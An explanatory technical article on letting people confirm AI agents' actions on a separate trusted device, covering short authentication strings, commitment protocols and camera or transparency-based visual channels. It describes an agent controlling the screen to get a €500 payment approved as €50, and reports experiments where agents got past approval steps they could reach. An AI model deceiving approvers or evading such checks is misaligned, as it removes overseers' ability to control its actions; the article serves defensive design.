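# Confirming an AI agent's actions on a separate trusted device: what short authentication strings and visual channels guarantee

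## The approval step and who controls the screen

An AI agent is a program in which a language model calls other software to send messages, delete files, run commands or move money for a person. At an approval step, such an action waits until a person allows or refuses it. Agents make mistakes, and outsiders can manipulate them through the text they read, so the pause gives someone a chance to intervene before an irreversible action. Engineers call the general practice "human in the loop". *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* (2026) traces it partly to aviation, where the human guards against unintended harm, and partly to autonomous weapons, where the human authorizes consequential acts. It also cites the European Union's AI Act, which requires effective human oversight, including the ability to override a system's output.

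A person approving an agent's action sees it only as described on a screen, and often the agent writes that description or runs on the computer that controls the screen. Suppose a user asks an agent to pay €50 to Alice. The screen shows "Pay €50 to Alice?" and the user clicks yes, but the request the agent submitted to the bank is for €500 to someone else's account. The bank therefore receives an approval for a payment the user never saw.

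Cryptographers have long studied how people can check that two machines hold the same data by comparing a short string or pointing a camera at a display. They have also studied how to authorize a transaction from an untrusted computer. Both lines of research suggest moving the approval to a separate device that the agent cannot access, but both depend on conditions that may fail when one of the machines is running an agent.

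Consumer products already resemble the example. OpenAI's *Introducing ChatGPT Wallet* (2026) describes a wallet that lets agents pay without seeing the user's card details and requires a security check for every purchase. According to Constantin's *OpenAI wants ChatGPT Wallet to be ‘safe and easy to use’* (2026), the user reviews the items, the total and the card, then approves with a check such as Face ID or a fingerprint scan. Fortune (2026) reported in June that Visa also expected most agent purchases to begin with a notification for the consumer to approve. A fingerprint is good evidence that the right person touched the sensor, but whether it is also evidence that they agreed to €500 rather than €50 depends on where the text on the review screen came from. OpenAI expects users to eventually let agents handle whole purchases, within limits on spending, category or time period.

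### How common approval steps are

Wang, Li and Tian (2026), in *Reframing LLM Agent Security as an Agent–Human Interaction Problem*, examined 21 production agent systems as of April 2026, alongside 59 academic papers and 26 security plug-ins. Fifteen of the 21 systems (71%) let a person approve or reject individual operations while the agent runs. Sixteen let users set boundaries, such as permitted folders, and fourteen let them write rules. *Approve What, Exactly?* (Kodathala, Pollishetty and Cargill, 2026) repeats the figure of 15 out of 21 in its discussion of step-up authorization, which means asking for extra confirmation when an action is risky.

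The survey relies on public documentation, engineering blogs and developers' published safety reports, so it misses whatever companies do not describe. It also counts systems that offer an approval step somewhere, which says little about how many actions actually pass through one. (The number 21 turns up twice in this literature. *Let the Agent Do It?* (2026) summarizes the Wang survey next to an unrelated study by Michael and Roesner, which reviewed 21 proposals for permission systems.)

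Developers mostly reserve approval for actions they consider risky. *The 2025 AI Agent Index* (Staufer, Feng et al., 2026) documented 30 widely used agents as of the end of 2025. Command-line agents asked for explicit confirmation before editing files or running commands. Browser agents with approval steps used them only for high-risk actions such as logging in and paying. Two browser agents, Perplexity's Comet and Browser Use's agent, gave the user no way to take part once a task had started. Payments are therefore among the actions more likely to prompt a request for approval, but an agent may still make one without asking.

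Approval prompts vary a good deal in what they show. Wang and colleagues found that in most production systems the user approves a single command or call at a time. In ChatGPT Actions and the default mode of the agent Manus, the prompt contains little more than a request to allow the action. Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, shows the raw command by default, which few people other than programmers can judge. Some systems show a line-by-line comparison of a file before and after an edit, or a plan of the whole task, but not in the everyday prompt. A bare request to allow the action would hide the €500 payment without stating anything false, because it would name neither the amount nor the payee.

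The April snapshot is now out of date in one respect. Anthropic's *Auto mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced in August that an automated check would replace approval of each action by default for new sessions on several paid plans, and an October update extended the default to most Claude apps on the Pro, Max and Team plans. The check lets safe actions proceed and blocks risky ones, and Claude Code returns to manual approval after three blocks in a row or twenty in a session. Anthropic still recommends that people review high-stakes changes to production infrastructure. If other developers follow, people will answer fewer routine prompts, and a larger share of the remaining approvals will concern actions where a mistake would do serious harm.

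### The path of a request

The approval step involves four parties: a person who wants something done, a terminal, a service and a trusted device. The terminal is the computer and screen through which the person works with the agent, and it is safest to assume that the agent controls it unless there is reason to think otherwise. The service carries out the action once it accepts an approval. It could be a bank, or a gateway (a checkpoint between the agent and its tools) that the agent cannot alter. The trusted device is outside the agent's control and can hold keys and compute on the person's behalf. *I-HITL* (Breckenridge, Vilardell and colleagues, 2026) uses nearly the same arrangement. It calls the terminal the platform, and it allows the trusted device's role to be filled by secure hardware inside the computer, a device the person carries, or even a place such as a bank branch.

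In the example, the person types "pay €50 to Alice" and the agent sends the bank a request for €500 to another account. The bank holds the payment and asks for approval of it. That question travels back to the terminal, which displays a different one. The person clicks yes, the terminal passes the yes to the bank, and the bank matches it to the payment it is holding. Every message between person and bank has crossed a machine that the agent controls, in both directions. A trusted device changes the two ends of the route:

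```
Without a trusted device
  request:  service → terminal → person
  answer:   person → terminal → service

With a trusted device
  request:  service → terminal → trusted device → person
  answer:   person → trusted device → terminal → service
```

The terminal can still relay data between the service and the device on the second route, provided that they can detect any tampering. Some designs connect the two directly instead.

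Breckenridge and colleagues assume that the service is honest, executes exactly the approved action, and decides which actions need approval. They also assume that the agent cannot physically press a button on another device. Trusting the service is natural enough for a bank payment, but less so for deleting files on the user's own laptop, where the agent and the files share a machine with no independent party between them. In that case, someone has to build the service as an isolated program that alone has permission to delete the files.

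### Channels, hashes, commitments and signatures

A channel is a path from one party to another in one direction. Breckenridge and colleagues sort channels by what an attacker can do on them:

| Channel | Can the attacker read messages? | Can the attacker insert false ones? |
|---|---|---|
| Insecure | Yes | Yes |
| Authentic | Yes | No |
| Confidential | No | Yes |
| Secure | No | No |

A familiar speaker addressing a public square has an authentic channel to the crowd because everyone can hear and nobody else can pass for the speaker. A locked letterbox is a confidential channel to its owner because strangers cannot read what is inside, though they can add letters of their own. Two parties may have an authentic channel in one direction and an insecure one in the other. The attacker can delay or drop messages on all four kinds of channel. An agent in the middle can therefore always prevent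 a payment, so the guarantees cover only payments that go through.

An out-of-band channel is a path separate from the main connection on which an attacker cannot forge messages. It can usually carry only a little data. When a person or a camera reads the messages from a screen, it is called a visual channel. The guarantee against forgery covers only the path from the screen to the reader. If the agent makes the terminal display a false amount, a camera aimed at the terminal will accurately capture that false amount.

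Protocols that use these channels often rely on three cryptographic tools. The first is a hash function, which turns data of any length into a short, fixed-length value called a digest, often 256 bits long. If the hash function is good, nobody can feasibly find two different inputs with the same digest, so the digest of "€50 to Alice" can represent that message and will not match the digest of the €500 request.

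A commitment fixes a choice without revealing it, like a sealed envelope on a table. The party who made it can later open it to reveal the choice, but cannot change the choice.

The holder of a private key computes a digital signature from a message, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the private key produced the signature and that the message has not changed since. This proves that the key processed those exact bytes, but not that anyone read them. Kodathala and colleagues point out this gap in passkeys, the signing keys that phones and laptops now use in place of passwords. The hardware that holds the passkey signs the data it receives without displaying it, so the user sees only what the page shows.

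### How much the agent controls

Whether an approval can be trusted depends on what the agent can access. Kodathala and colleagues list the relevant positions: the agent's own memory, every tool it can use, every surface it reads or writes (including the chat with its user), the computer it runs on, and any credentials stored there. Three levels of control cover most of the important cases.

The weakest is *text control*, where honest software delivers the approval request and returns the answer, but the agent supplies the wording. The bank's app might show a card on the user's phone with a description the agent has written, "Pay €50 to Alice", when the actual request is to pay €500 to someone else. The user's tap is genuine, and the agent could not have produced it, but it approves the €500 payment because the user relied on the description and the bank applied their answer to the request.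 Trusted rendering addresses this case by using code the agent can't influence to generate the text from the actual action.

With *terminal control*, the agent determines everything the screen shows and can read and generate keystrokes and clicks. It can display a perfect copy of the bank's page with the wrong amount, or skip the display and send the approval itself. A password doesn't help if the person types it into the same machine. Breckenridge and colleagues assume this level of control throughout. They concede that the assumption is strong, but defend it by arguing that agents are entering all kinds of computing platforms. An agent with less control can sometimes get the same result. If the approval step is a "reply yes to continue" message in the agent's own chat, the agent writes the question and can write to the channel that carries the answer, even if it controls nothing else on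 the computer.

*Extended control* adds the person's phone or email to what the agent controls. If a one-time code arrives in an inbox that the agent manages, the agent can read it. A check's independence depends on where it takes place, whatever technology it uses. Kodathala and colleagues observe that even a passkey gives no independence if it is stored on the agent's own machine. Under extended control, the phone is no longer a trusted device, and the person needs another. Their analysis does not cover a compromised phone. A design that sends approvals to a phone therefore depends on each user's set-up, and the user can weaken the check without noticing, for example by giving the agent access to email so that it can summarize newsletters.

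Breckenridge and colleagues found in experiments that agents built on many current models got past approval steps that they could access.

An agent can submit the wrong payment for several reasons. Someone may have planted an instruction in a web page or email that the agent read, which is called prompt injection. The agent may be misaligned, meaning that training left it pursuing something other than what its user wants. Or it may simply have made a mistake. An agent that has matched the name "Alice" to the wrong entry in an address book will write "Alice" on the screen but put a stranger's account number in the request.

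The cause of the mismatch affects how often it happens and how much effort goes into hiding it, and so how much protection is justified. It does not affect the analysis of a protocol, which depends only on what the agent can read, write and block. If a guarantee holds no matter what an agent with terminal control does, it also holds when the agent makes a mistake.

The service has no direct access to the screen or the person. It has only a request for a specific action, here sending €500 to a particular account, and a reply that arrives over a path the agent may control. If the approval step works, the service can accept a reply only when the person was shown that same request and approved it. Breckenridge and colleagues call this property approval-binding. The agent then couldn't use a yes to "€50 to Alice" to get the €500 transfer accepted. What must be true of the channels, the trusted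 device and its keys for an accepted reply to establish that the person approved this action?

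## How a short string can authenticate a long message

Before the user can approve a payment on a trusted device, the bank's request must reach that device intact, and it may have to pass through the terminal. Suppose the bank sends a request through the terminal to the user's phone for a payment of €500 to a stranger's account, and the agent replaces it with "€50 to Alice" on the way. To catch the swap, the bank and the phone could each compute a short value, which the user then compares over a channel the agent cannot forge. For example, a clerk might read out the bank's value over a landline. Both ends are honest here and the agent sits between them, which cryptographers call a "man in the middle" position.

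### Comparing a truncated hash

The obvious value to compare is a digest of the message, truncated to a length people can manage. A 20-bit digest, about six decimal digits, has just over a million possible values, so a random change to the message would go unnoticed about once in a million times.

But the agent can search for a change that leaves the digest the same. Payment requests usually have room for free text, such as a reference line. The agent can write "€50 to Alice" with a million different references, hash each version, and send the phone one whose digest equals that of the €500 request. It does this on its own machine, so nobody sees the failed attempts. For a k-bit digest, the search takes about 2^k trials, and an ordinary computer can do a million in about a second.

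The search is even easier if the agent wrote both messages, as it did here by submitting the €500 request. It can then vary both and look for any pair whose short strings match. The number of pairs grows much faster than the number of messages (the "birthday effect"), so about 2^(k/2) versions of each message are enough, or roughly a thousand of each for a 20-bit string.

A much longer digest defeats both searches. Vaudenay's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels Based on Short Authenticated Strings* (2005) puts the minimum at 160 bits if no one should be able to find any two messages with the same digest, since a birthday search then takes about 2^80 steps. Eighty bits are enough if the attacker has to match a digest that someone else has already fixed, which a hash function with second-preimage resistance makes infeasible. This is the case when an honest device generates a public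 key, because the attacker can vary only the substitute key. Pasini's *Secure Communications over Insecure Channels* (2005) extends the use of the shorter digest to messages that an attacker may have written. The sender makes a randomized commitment to the message and authenticates only a hash of that commitment, so the attacker cannot prepare a matching pair in advance.

In *Secure Device Pairing Based on a Visual Channel*, Saxena, Ekberg and colleagues accept 48 bits for a key that exists only during one pairing, but they warn that such figures can only rise.

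People do sometimes compare full digests. Pasini mentions OpenSSH, a program for logging in to remote computers, and the encryption program PGP, which both rely on users to check the digest of a public key. Vaudenay equates 160 bits to 16 short English words. Comparing 16 words might be tolerable once, when setting up a server, but hardly before every payment.

### Vaudenay's protocol

Vaudenay's solution keeps the string short by having both the sender and the receiver contribute randomness in a particular order. Here the bank is the sender, A, the phone is the receiver, B, and the payment request is the message, m. All of the protocol's messages except the last pass through the terminal, where the agent can read and change them.

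```
1.  bank → phone   m and c, where c commits the bank to m and a secret random R_A
2.  phone → bank   R_B, a fresh random string
3.  bank → phone   d, which opens c and reveals R_A
4.  bank → phone   R_A ⊕ R_B, over the authentic channel
```

R_A and R_B are each k bits long. The symbol ⊕ means "exclusive or", which compares two strings bit by bit and gives 1 where they differ and 0 where they agree. For example, 1011 ⊕ 0110 = 1101. The phone opens the commitment, computes R_A ⊕ R_B itself, and accepts m only if the result equals the string from step 4, which is called the short authentication string, or SAS.

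The SAS is a random number that contains no information about the payment. Only the commitment c connects it to the message m. If the agent replaces m, it must also replace c, and the new c fixes the agent's substitute for R_A before the agent knows what the phone will contribute.

The bank can build the commitment with a hash function. It hashes m, R_A and another 80 random bits together to get a 160-bit c. Later it reveals R_A and the extra bits, and the phone repeats the calculation to check c. If the hash left out the extra bits, the agent could find R_A by hashing all 2^k candidates. The protocol still uses a long digest, but only the machines handle it.

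### What the agent can try

To fool the phone, the agent has to run two sessions, one with the bank about the real request and one with the phone about the false one. It sends the phone a false message and a commitment to its own value, R_A′. It sends the bank a value R_B′ in place of the phone's R_B. The bank then announces R_A ⊕ R_B′, while the phone expects R_A′ ⊕ R_B. The agent succeeds if these are equal. It can choose R_A′ and R_B′, and it can interleave the sessions in two essentially different ways.

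Suppose the agent deals with the bank first. It sends R_B′, the bank opens its commitment, and the agent learns which string the bank will announce. The agent must then send the phone a commitment, which fixes R_A′, before the phone draws R_B at random and reveals it. Only one of the 2^k possible draws makes the phone's string match the bank's.

Now suppose the agent contacts the phone before answering the bank. It sends the false message and commitment, and the phone replies with R_B. The agent now knows which string the phone will accept. To make the bank announce the same string, it must choose R_B′ = R_A ⊕ R_A′ ⊕ R_B. But the bank doesn't reveal R_A until it has received R_B′, so the agent can only guess, again with one chance in 2^k of being right.

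In both orders, an honest party reveals a random value only after the agent has made its last useful choice. The agent therefore can't test a million candidates in private, as it could with the truncated hash. Each guess requires a live session, and a wrong guess leaves the user with two strings that don't match.

Vaudenay proved that when the string has k bits, an attacker with one attempt succeeds with probability at most 2^−k + ε, unless it has enough computing time to break the commitment. The small term ε allows for weaker attacks on the commitment. With 20 bits, the bound is about one in a million. No protocol with a k-bit string can do substantially better, because an attacker can always guess. Pasini proves this limit in general.

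The theorem requires a commitment scheme to do more than hide a value and fix it. With some schemes, an attacker who doesn't know the hidden value can still turn one commitment into another that contains the same value but carries a different message. The agent could then reuse the bank's R_A, pass R_B along unchanged, and get matching strings every time. Vaudenay excludes such schemes by requiring the commitment to be extractable or equivocable. Roughly, this means that someone with special powers that nobody has in practice could read the hidden value (extractable) or open the commitment to any value they liked (equivocable). The hash construction qualifies if one treats the hash function as perfectly random.

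### How long the string should be

An agent may get more than one attempt. It could hold back one of the bank's strings and start new sessions with the phone until one session's expected string matched it. This takes about 2^k sessions and produces many conspicuous failures. It could also collect the bank's strings over many sessions until it had almost every possible one, which is less noticeable. If it combines the two methods, it has a fair chance of a match after about 2^(k/2) sessions on each side, or about a thousand for a 20-bit string.

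If the sender takes part in Q_A sessions and the receiver in Q_B, the attacker's chance of success is at most about Q_A·Q_B·2^−k. This follows from the limit of about 2^−k for a single attempt. A successful attack matches one of the sender's sessions with one of the receiver's, and there are Q_A·Q_B possible pairs. An attacker could pick one pair at random beforehand, attack only that pair, and simulate all the other sessions on its own computer. It would pick the right pair with probability 1/(Q_A·Q_B), so if the original attack succeeded more often than the bound permits, this version would exceed the single-attempt limit.

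To keep the attacker's chance below p, then, k must be at least log2(Q_A·Q_B/p). Vaudenay applied this to a network of about a million devices (2^20), each of which runs the protocol at most 1,024 times (2^10), and to two parties on their own:

| What the string protects | Q_A·Q_B | Accepted chance p | Length needed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every device in the network | 2^29 · 2^29 = 2^58 | 2^−10 | 68 bits |
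| One particular receiver in the network | 2^30 · 2^10 = 2^40 | 2^−10 | 50 bits |
| Two parties with three tries | 3 · 3 = 9 | 3·10^−4 | 14.9 bits, rounded up to 15 |

The whole network runs at most 2^30 sessions, and the worst case for the defenders is an even split between senders and receivers. A single receiver takes part in only 2^10 sessions, which saves 18 bits. The 3·10^−4 in the last row is the chance of guessing a four-digit PIN in three tries at a cash machine. The paper's formula for that row omits a square and would give 13.9 bits, but the stated answer of 15 is correct. A person could read out 50 bits as five short words, or 15 bits as a five-digit number.

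Payment approvals resemble the last row only if something limits the number of tries, because an agent with terminal control can submit requests all day. If the bank and the phone each allowed 100 sessions with a 20-bit string, the bound would be 10,000/2^20, or almost 1%. The agent would be much less likely to succeed if the phone opened one session at a time and each string had to arrive immediately or not at all. Each of the bank's 100 strings would then give the agent only one chance, and its total probability of success would be about one in 10,000. Stopping after a few mismatches would reduce the risk further.

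Vaudenay proposed using the protocol to authenticate a public key, which can then authenticate all later messages, rather than running it for each one. For approvals, the natural time to do this is enrolment, when the bank learns which key belongs to the user's phone. The user compares a string once, and from then on the phone can sign its answers and the bank can check the signatures.

### Weak and strong channels

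An earlier design, MANA I ("manual authentication"), uses fewer messages. Gehrmann, Mitchell and Nyberg published it in 2004 for Bluetooth and similar wireless devices. The sender transmits m over the insecure connection, picks a random key K, and computes a short digest of m that depends on K. It then sends K and the digest over the authentic channel, and the receiver recomputes the digest from the message it received. The proposed versions need strings of only 16 to 20 bits, and the receiver never has to reply.

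Vaudenay found an attack that works if the agent can delay the string. During the delay, the agent reads K and the digest, then searches for a false message with the same digest under K. The digest is so short that this search is no harder than the one against a truncated hash. The agent then delivers the false message to the phone and releases the string, and the phone accepts the message. If the phone must already hold a message when the string is sent, the agent has to choose the false message before it knows K, which makes the search impossible.

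On an ordinary authentic channel, an attacker can still delay, drop or replay a string. Vaudenay calls this kind of channel weak. A strong channel also does at least one of three things: it delivers each string immediately or not at all, tells the sender whether the string arrived, or lets the sender check that the receiver is listening. MANA I is secure if the channel does the first or the third. Vaudenay's own protocol needs only a weak channel.

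Face-to-face conversation has all three extra properties. A telephone call lacks only guaranteed immediate delivery, and voicemail has none of the three. Pasini adds that a telephone call is authentic only if each person can recognize the other's voice, that a letter can get lost, and that ordinary email provides no security by itself. *Multichannel Security Protocols* (2007) recommends stating the properties of the channel that carries each protocol message. MANA I shows why, since the same messages are secure over a telephone call but insecure over voicemail. A text message or push notification is closer to voicemail because it may arrive late for innocent reasons.

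### One string out and one bit back

Vaudenay's basic protocol lets the phone confirm that the request came from the bank, but doesn't let the bank authenticate the phone. When two devices pair, each must confirm that it has the other's real public key, so his two-way version sends a k-bit string in each direction. *Alice Meets Bob* (Kumar, Saxena and Uzun) describes how later researchers reduced the wireless messages from four to three, and then replaced one of the two strings with a single bit.

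Saxena and colleagues describe a version of this. Device A sends its public key and the hash of a long random value. Device B replies with its own public key and random value. A then reveals its random value, and B checks it against the hash. Both devices compute a digest of 15 to 20 bits from the two keys and the two random values. A sends its digest to B over the authentic channel. B compares it with its own and indicates whether it accepts, and the user tells A the result.

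The digest is again a truncated hash, but the random values remove the weakness. An attacker inserting its own key must choose that key, and any substitute random values, before it learns the honest ones. With an n-bit digest, the attacker succeeds with probability 2^−n in each direction, and more computing power does not help unless it can break the commitment. Since the digest covers both keys, one comparison is enough for both devices.

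The bit the user returns to A needs protection too. If B rejects and the user presses "accepted" on A out of habit, A will use the attacker's key.

### Strings in everyday use

The ZRTP protocol uses a short string to protect voice calls over the internet. *ZRTP* (Zimmermann, Johnston and Callas, 2011) specifies that the two phones first agree on a key by the Diffie–Hellman method. Each phone sends the other a public value computed from a secret number, and both derive the same key from their own secret number and the public value they receive. An eavesdropper cannot derive this key, but a man in the middle can agree on a separate key with each phone and relay the conversation. To detect this, both phones display a short string that depends on the key, and the callers compare the strings aloud.

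In ZRTP, the phone that starts the key agreement first sends a hash of its public value and reveals the value only after the other phone has replied. With a 16-bit string, this leaves a wiretapper one chance in 65,536 of escaping notice. Without the hash, he could collect both callers' public values and try values of his own until both phones would show the same string. Because of the birthday effect, a few hundred candidates for each side would give him a good chance of finding a match. ZRTP also saves some key material from each call and mixes it into the next, so callers who never compare strings still have some protection, provided nobody intercepted their first call.

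The commitment is useful only if the software checks it. Schürmann, Kabus and colleagues tested six ZRTP apps in *Wiretapping End-to-End Encrypted VoIP Calls* (2017) and found that one, Linphone for Android, accepted a public value that did not match the earlier hash. An attacker could send a meaningless hash, wait for the victim's public value, and then search for a value of his own that produced the string he wanted. After t tries at a b-bit string, his chance of success is 1 − (1 − 2^−b)^t. For ZRTP's two-word strings, which have 16 bits, the chance is 63% after 65,536 tries. Its four-character strings have 20 bits and require about a million tries for the same chance.

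The researchers built a working attack against Linphone and could choose which four characters the app displayed. Callers who carefully compared their strings would have found that they matched, even though the wiretapper was still on the line. The screen would not have shown that the app had skipped a check.

This flaw was in one program, so a proof about the protocol's design would not have revealed it. Designs need checking as well, and the usual methods have to be adapted somewhat for strings short enough to guess. In *Formal verification of protocols based on short authenticated strings*, Delaune, Kremer and Robin (2017) proposed a model in which the attacker can guess these strings. They had in mind protocols in which people copy or compare short codes, such as two-factor logins and the 3D Secure checks on card payments.

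Many more people have seen these strings through Bluetooth. In its older pairing method, the user typed the same PIN into both devices. As Vaudenay notes, this was insecure unless the PIN was long or nobody could listen to the radio exchange. Bluetooth 2.1, from 2007, introduced numeric comparison. Both devices show a six-digit number, and the user confirms on each that the numbers match. The devices compute the number from their public keys and two fresh random values, and one device commits to its random value before the other reveals its own.

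Six digits amount to just under 20 bits, so a man in the middle has a one in a million chance of succeeding per attempt. This length is typical, and *Lights, Camera, Action!* (2017) also gives about 20 bits for the strings that people compare when pairing devices. Kumar and colleagues mention an experiment with four-, six- and eight-digit numbers. Four digits would raise the attacker's chance to one in 10,000, and eight would lower it to one in 100 million. A headset without a display cannot take part in the comparison, and usually pairs with no protection against a man in the middle.

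### Reusing the first message

Recent work has made the exchange easier to add to messaging apps. *Security without Trusted Third Parties* (Gu, Jarecki and colleagues, Asiacrypt, 2025) replaces the one-time commitment with a verifiable random function. Only the holder of a private key can compute this function, and its outputs look random to everyone else. Once the holder reveals an output, anyone with the public key can check it. Publishing the public key fixes all the outputs in advance without revealing any of them, so it can serve as a commitment for many sessions.

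Earlier lightweight protocols needed three messages, sent one after another. The new one needs two rounds. Both parties can send at the same time in each round, and they can reuse the first round in later sessions. The public keys have the same form as those in X3DH, the key agreement method behind Signal and WhatsApp, so an app could add the protocol to X3DH with one extra round. X3DH normally relies on the app's operator to hand out the right public keys. With the addition, two users who compare a string have a secure connection even if an attacker has taken over the operator's key server. The string is no shorter than before, at 20 bits in the paper's example.

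The 2025 protocol has a drawback for private messaging. X3DH is deniable, which means a record of the exchange does not prove that two people set up a connection. Jarecki, Nazarian and Rai (2026), in *X3DH with Deniable Authentication without Trusted Third Parties*, point out that the 2025 protocol does leave such proof, because a verifiable random function is essentially a signature. They almost restore deniability with a variant whose outputs only the intended recipient can check. Deniability probably matters less for approving payments, where a bank has good reason to want evidence of what passed between it and the user's phone.

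### Assumptions

All of these protocols assume that both endpoints are honest. *Actor-network procedures* (2011) states this assumption in a theorem about pairing two devices with a person's help. The theorem requires an authentic visual channel, two honest devices, and an honest person who gives both devices the same value. The bank and the user's phone can meet these conditions, but the terminal cannot be an endpoint because an agent that controls it can make it display whatever string the user expects to see.

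The string must also reach the user unforged. If a clerk reads it over the telephone, the user must be able to tell the clerk from an imitator. Schürmann and colleagues cite studies in which people often failed to notice a forged voice, and voice-cloning software has improved greatly since then.

Finally, the person has to compare the strings. Schürmann and colleagues mention that an early formal proof of ZRTP's security assumed that callers did this correctly. The bound of one in a million depends on the same assumption. If the user taps "match" without looking, the agent's false message gets through every time, however long the string is.

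## Sending data from a screen to a camera or an eye

A phone can make the comparison that a hurried user skips. If the bank's machine displays a value as a barcode, the phone photographs it and checks every bit, and the user only has to point the camera. Since nobody has to read digits aloud, the value can be much longer, such as a full hash or even the whole payment request.

Over a radio link, a phone cannot tell the machine in front of it from one in the next room using the same name. With a visual channel, the user chooses the machine by pointing the camera at it. Researchers call this demonstrative identification, and Fomichev, Álvarez and colleagues (2017), in *Survey and Systematization of Secure Device Pairing*, explain that out-of-band channels depend on it. Designers should not assume the channel is secret, because anyone looking over the user's shoulder can photograph the same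 screen.

### Photographing the hash of a key

McCune, Perrig and Reiter (2005), in *Seeing-is-believing*, built a system of this kind for camera phones. Earlier proposals for putting keys in barcodes had assumed that nobody else could see the barcode, and Seeing-Is-Believing dropped that assumption. Suppose a machine in a bank branch has to give its public key to a customer's phone:

```
1.  machine → phone   hash of the machine's public key, as a barcode on its screen
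2.  machine → phone   the public key itself, by radio
3.  phone             hashes the key from step 2 and compares it with the barcode
```

An attacker can replace the key in step 2, but the hash will then not match and the phone will stop. The protocol needs no commitment because the hash is too long for the attacker to find a second key that matches it.

As Saxena and colleagues describe the system, each barcode measured about 2.5 cm on a side and held 83 bits, with 15 used to correct reading errors and 68 left for the hash. That is enough for a key made for a single pairing, but short of the 80 bits they want for a permanent one. A device could show several barcodes in sequence to send a longer hash. A device with no screen could carry a printed label instead, but it would then have to keep the same key permanently.

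To authenticate each other, two devices must each photograph the other's barcode. In McCune's user trials the process took 8 seconds on average, although a phone needed only about one second to recognize a barcode. Saxena and colleagues blame some of the delay on swapping roles.

A machine without a camera cannot photograph the phone. At most, it can display a barcode containing a secret key and check that the reply uses that key. This shows that whoever replied could see the screen, a weaker property called "presence". In a bank branch, the reply could therefore come from the next person in the queue.

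### One image and one bit back

Saxena and colleagues found that two devices can authenticate each other with one photograph. The devices exchange public keys by radio, and each hashes the two keys together. One device displays its digest, and the other photographs it and checks it against its own. The user then passes the result back to the first device as a single bit, as in their short-string protocol.

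This version needs a digest of about 160 bits, longer than the one Seeing-Is-Believing needs, because the attacker chooses a substitute key for each side and can run a birthday search.

The short-string protocol needs so few bits that a device can send them with a single blinking light, which means even a headset or a wireless access point can use it. A long gap represents a 1 and a short gap represents a 0. Phone cameras of the time recorded about ten frames a second, which limited the speed to around five bits a second. At that rate, a 24-bit digest takes about five seconds, while 100 bytes of payment details would take 160 seconds.

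The phone may start recording in the middle of the digest, so the light keeps repeating it and the phone accepts the bits from any starting point. It also tolerates a few misread bits. Both allowances help an attacker. If the phone accepts all n rotations of an n-bit digest and up to k errors, a random string passes with probability at most

```
p = n · [C(n,0) + C(n,1) + … + C(n,k)] / 2^n
```

where C(n,i) is the number of ways to choose i wrong bits out of n. The prototype used 24 bits and allowed one error, which gives 24 · 25 / 2^24, or about 0.00004. So the 24 bits give roughly the protection of an exact 15-bit match. Allowing three errors would raise the figure to 0.0033 (the paper prints 0.0064, which does not follow from its formula). The researchers considered 0.00004 acceptable for someone pairing their own equipment, but too high for a device in a public place that pairs thousands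 of times a day.

Twenty people, mostly students aged 18 to 29, tried the method with two phones. The study measured speed and ease of use. Participants took 47 seconds on average the first time and 39 the second. All of them correctly passed on the result, but the test phone always reported success, so the study did not test whether people would reject a failed pairing. Kumar and colleagues left both camera methods out of their study of pairing between two people, partly because the devices have to be close together.

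### Watching a screen that may be lying

Both of these designs assume that the device with the screen can be trusted. Clarke, Gassend and colleagues (2002) drop this assumption in *The untrusted computer problem and camera-based authentication*. They consider someone who uses a public computer for banking and wants authenticated communication with a trusted remote computer. The person brings a trusted device with a camera to check the public computer's screen.

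In one arrangement, the device photographs the screen and checks that the picture matches what the remote computer sent. In another, it sends the photograph back through the public computer, and the remote computer reads the text in it. If the bank sent a page asking about €500 and the agent drew one asking about €50, either check should expose the difference. The device and the bank need keys to protect their messages, because the agent could otherwise forge the bank's page or substitute a different photograph.

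The camera has to monitor the screen for as long as the person uses the computer. *Securing Interactive Sessions Using Mobile Device through Visual Channel and Visual Inspection* (2010) describes an attack that is possible because a camera cannot capture a whole screen precisely in one view, and the messages may not all fit in one picture. An agent might show a genuine payee line from one request in one picture and a genuine amount from another request in the next. The paper proposes putting barcodes in the displayed content, using a technique from fragile watermarking, in which hidden marks break if someone alters the image. *IntegriScreen* (2020) returned to the idea of visually supervising what a user does on a compromised computer.

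### A transparency over the screen

A person can also check a message from the bank without any trusted computer. *Visual Authentication and Identification* (Naor and Pinkas, 1997) proposes giving the user a small printed transparency. The bank sends an image that looks like random dots, and the message appears when the user lays the transparency over it. Naor and Pinkas had payment smartcards in mind. A card has no display, so its owner has to trust the shop's terminal to show the right amount, much as the user in the example has to trust the agent's screen.

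The method splits a black-and-white picture into two "shares", one on the transparency and one on the screen. Each pixel of the picture becomes a 2 × 2 square on both shares, with two black dots and two clear ones. There are six ways to arrange the dots. The bank picks one at random for the transparency, then uses the same arrangement on the screen if the pixel is white and the opposite arrangement if it is black:

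```
               transparency    screen    together

white pixel        ■ ■          ■ ■        ■ ■
                   □ □          □ □        □ □

black pixel        ■ ■          □ □        ■ ■
                   □ □          ■ ■        ■ ■
```

A white pixel appears half black and a black pixel fully black, which leaves enough contrast to read the picture. Each pixel's square on the screen is equally likely to show any of the six arrangements of dots, whatever the pixel's colour, so the agent learns nothing about the message from them.

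A plain overlay keeps a message secret but does not authenticate it. Here the agent already knows the message, because it submitted the €500 request itself. If it replaces a square on the screen with the opposite arrangement, it flips that pixel between black and white, whatever pattern is on the transparency. By changing the right squares, it can turn "€500" into "€50" and write in Alice's name.

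Naor and Pinkas fix this by also hiding from the agent where the message will appear. In their simplest method, the transparency has two areas. The message appears in one, chosen at random in advance, and the other must come out completely black. Altering squares in the black area produces white specks, so the agent has at most a 50% chance of success. With k areas, the bank can repeat the message in any selection of them and leave the rest black, which lowers the chance to 1/(2^k − 1). With ten areas, the chance is one in 1,023, but each area has to be large enough for the whole message.

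Another method saves space by putting the message in a box at a random position. The agent must know this position to change the right squares. If the user notices every wrong pixel, the agent's chance of success is at most one divided by the number of possible positions. Real users miss some errors, and if they overlook up to t wrong pixels in the picture and up to t′ squares with the wrong number of black dots, the bound becomes 4(t + t′) divided by the number of positions. With 200 × 200 positions and ten oversights in total, the bound is 40/40,000, or one in a thousand.

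This bound applies only to a false message the agent chose in advance. Naor and Pinkas think this is enough for card payments, since the customer can learn the price from the shop first and reject any other amount. The bound also fits the example, where the user expects to see "€50 to Alice" and the agent has to produce exactly that message.

Their third method shows the message twice, in black on grey and in grey on black, and the user checks that the two agree. A grey pixel has three black dots. The agent can't tell from the screen's half of a grey pixel which of four arrangements is on the transparency, so it has at most a 1/4 chance of turning the pixel black. To change a message, it has to succeed at many pixels, and its chance of doing so falls exponentially with their number. However, the picture has less contrast.

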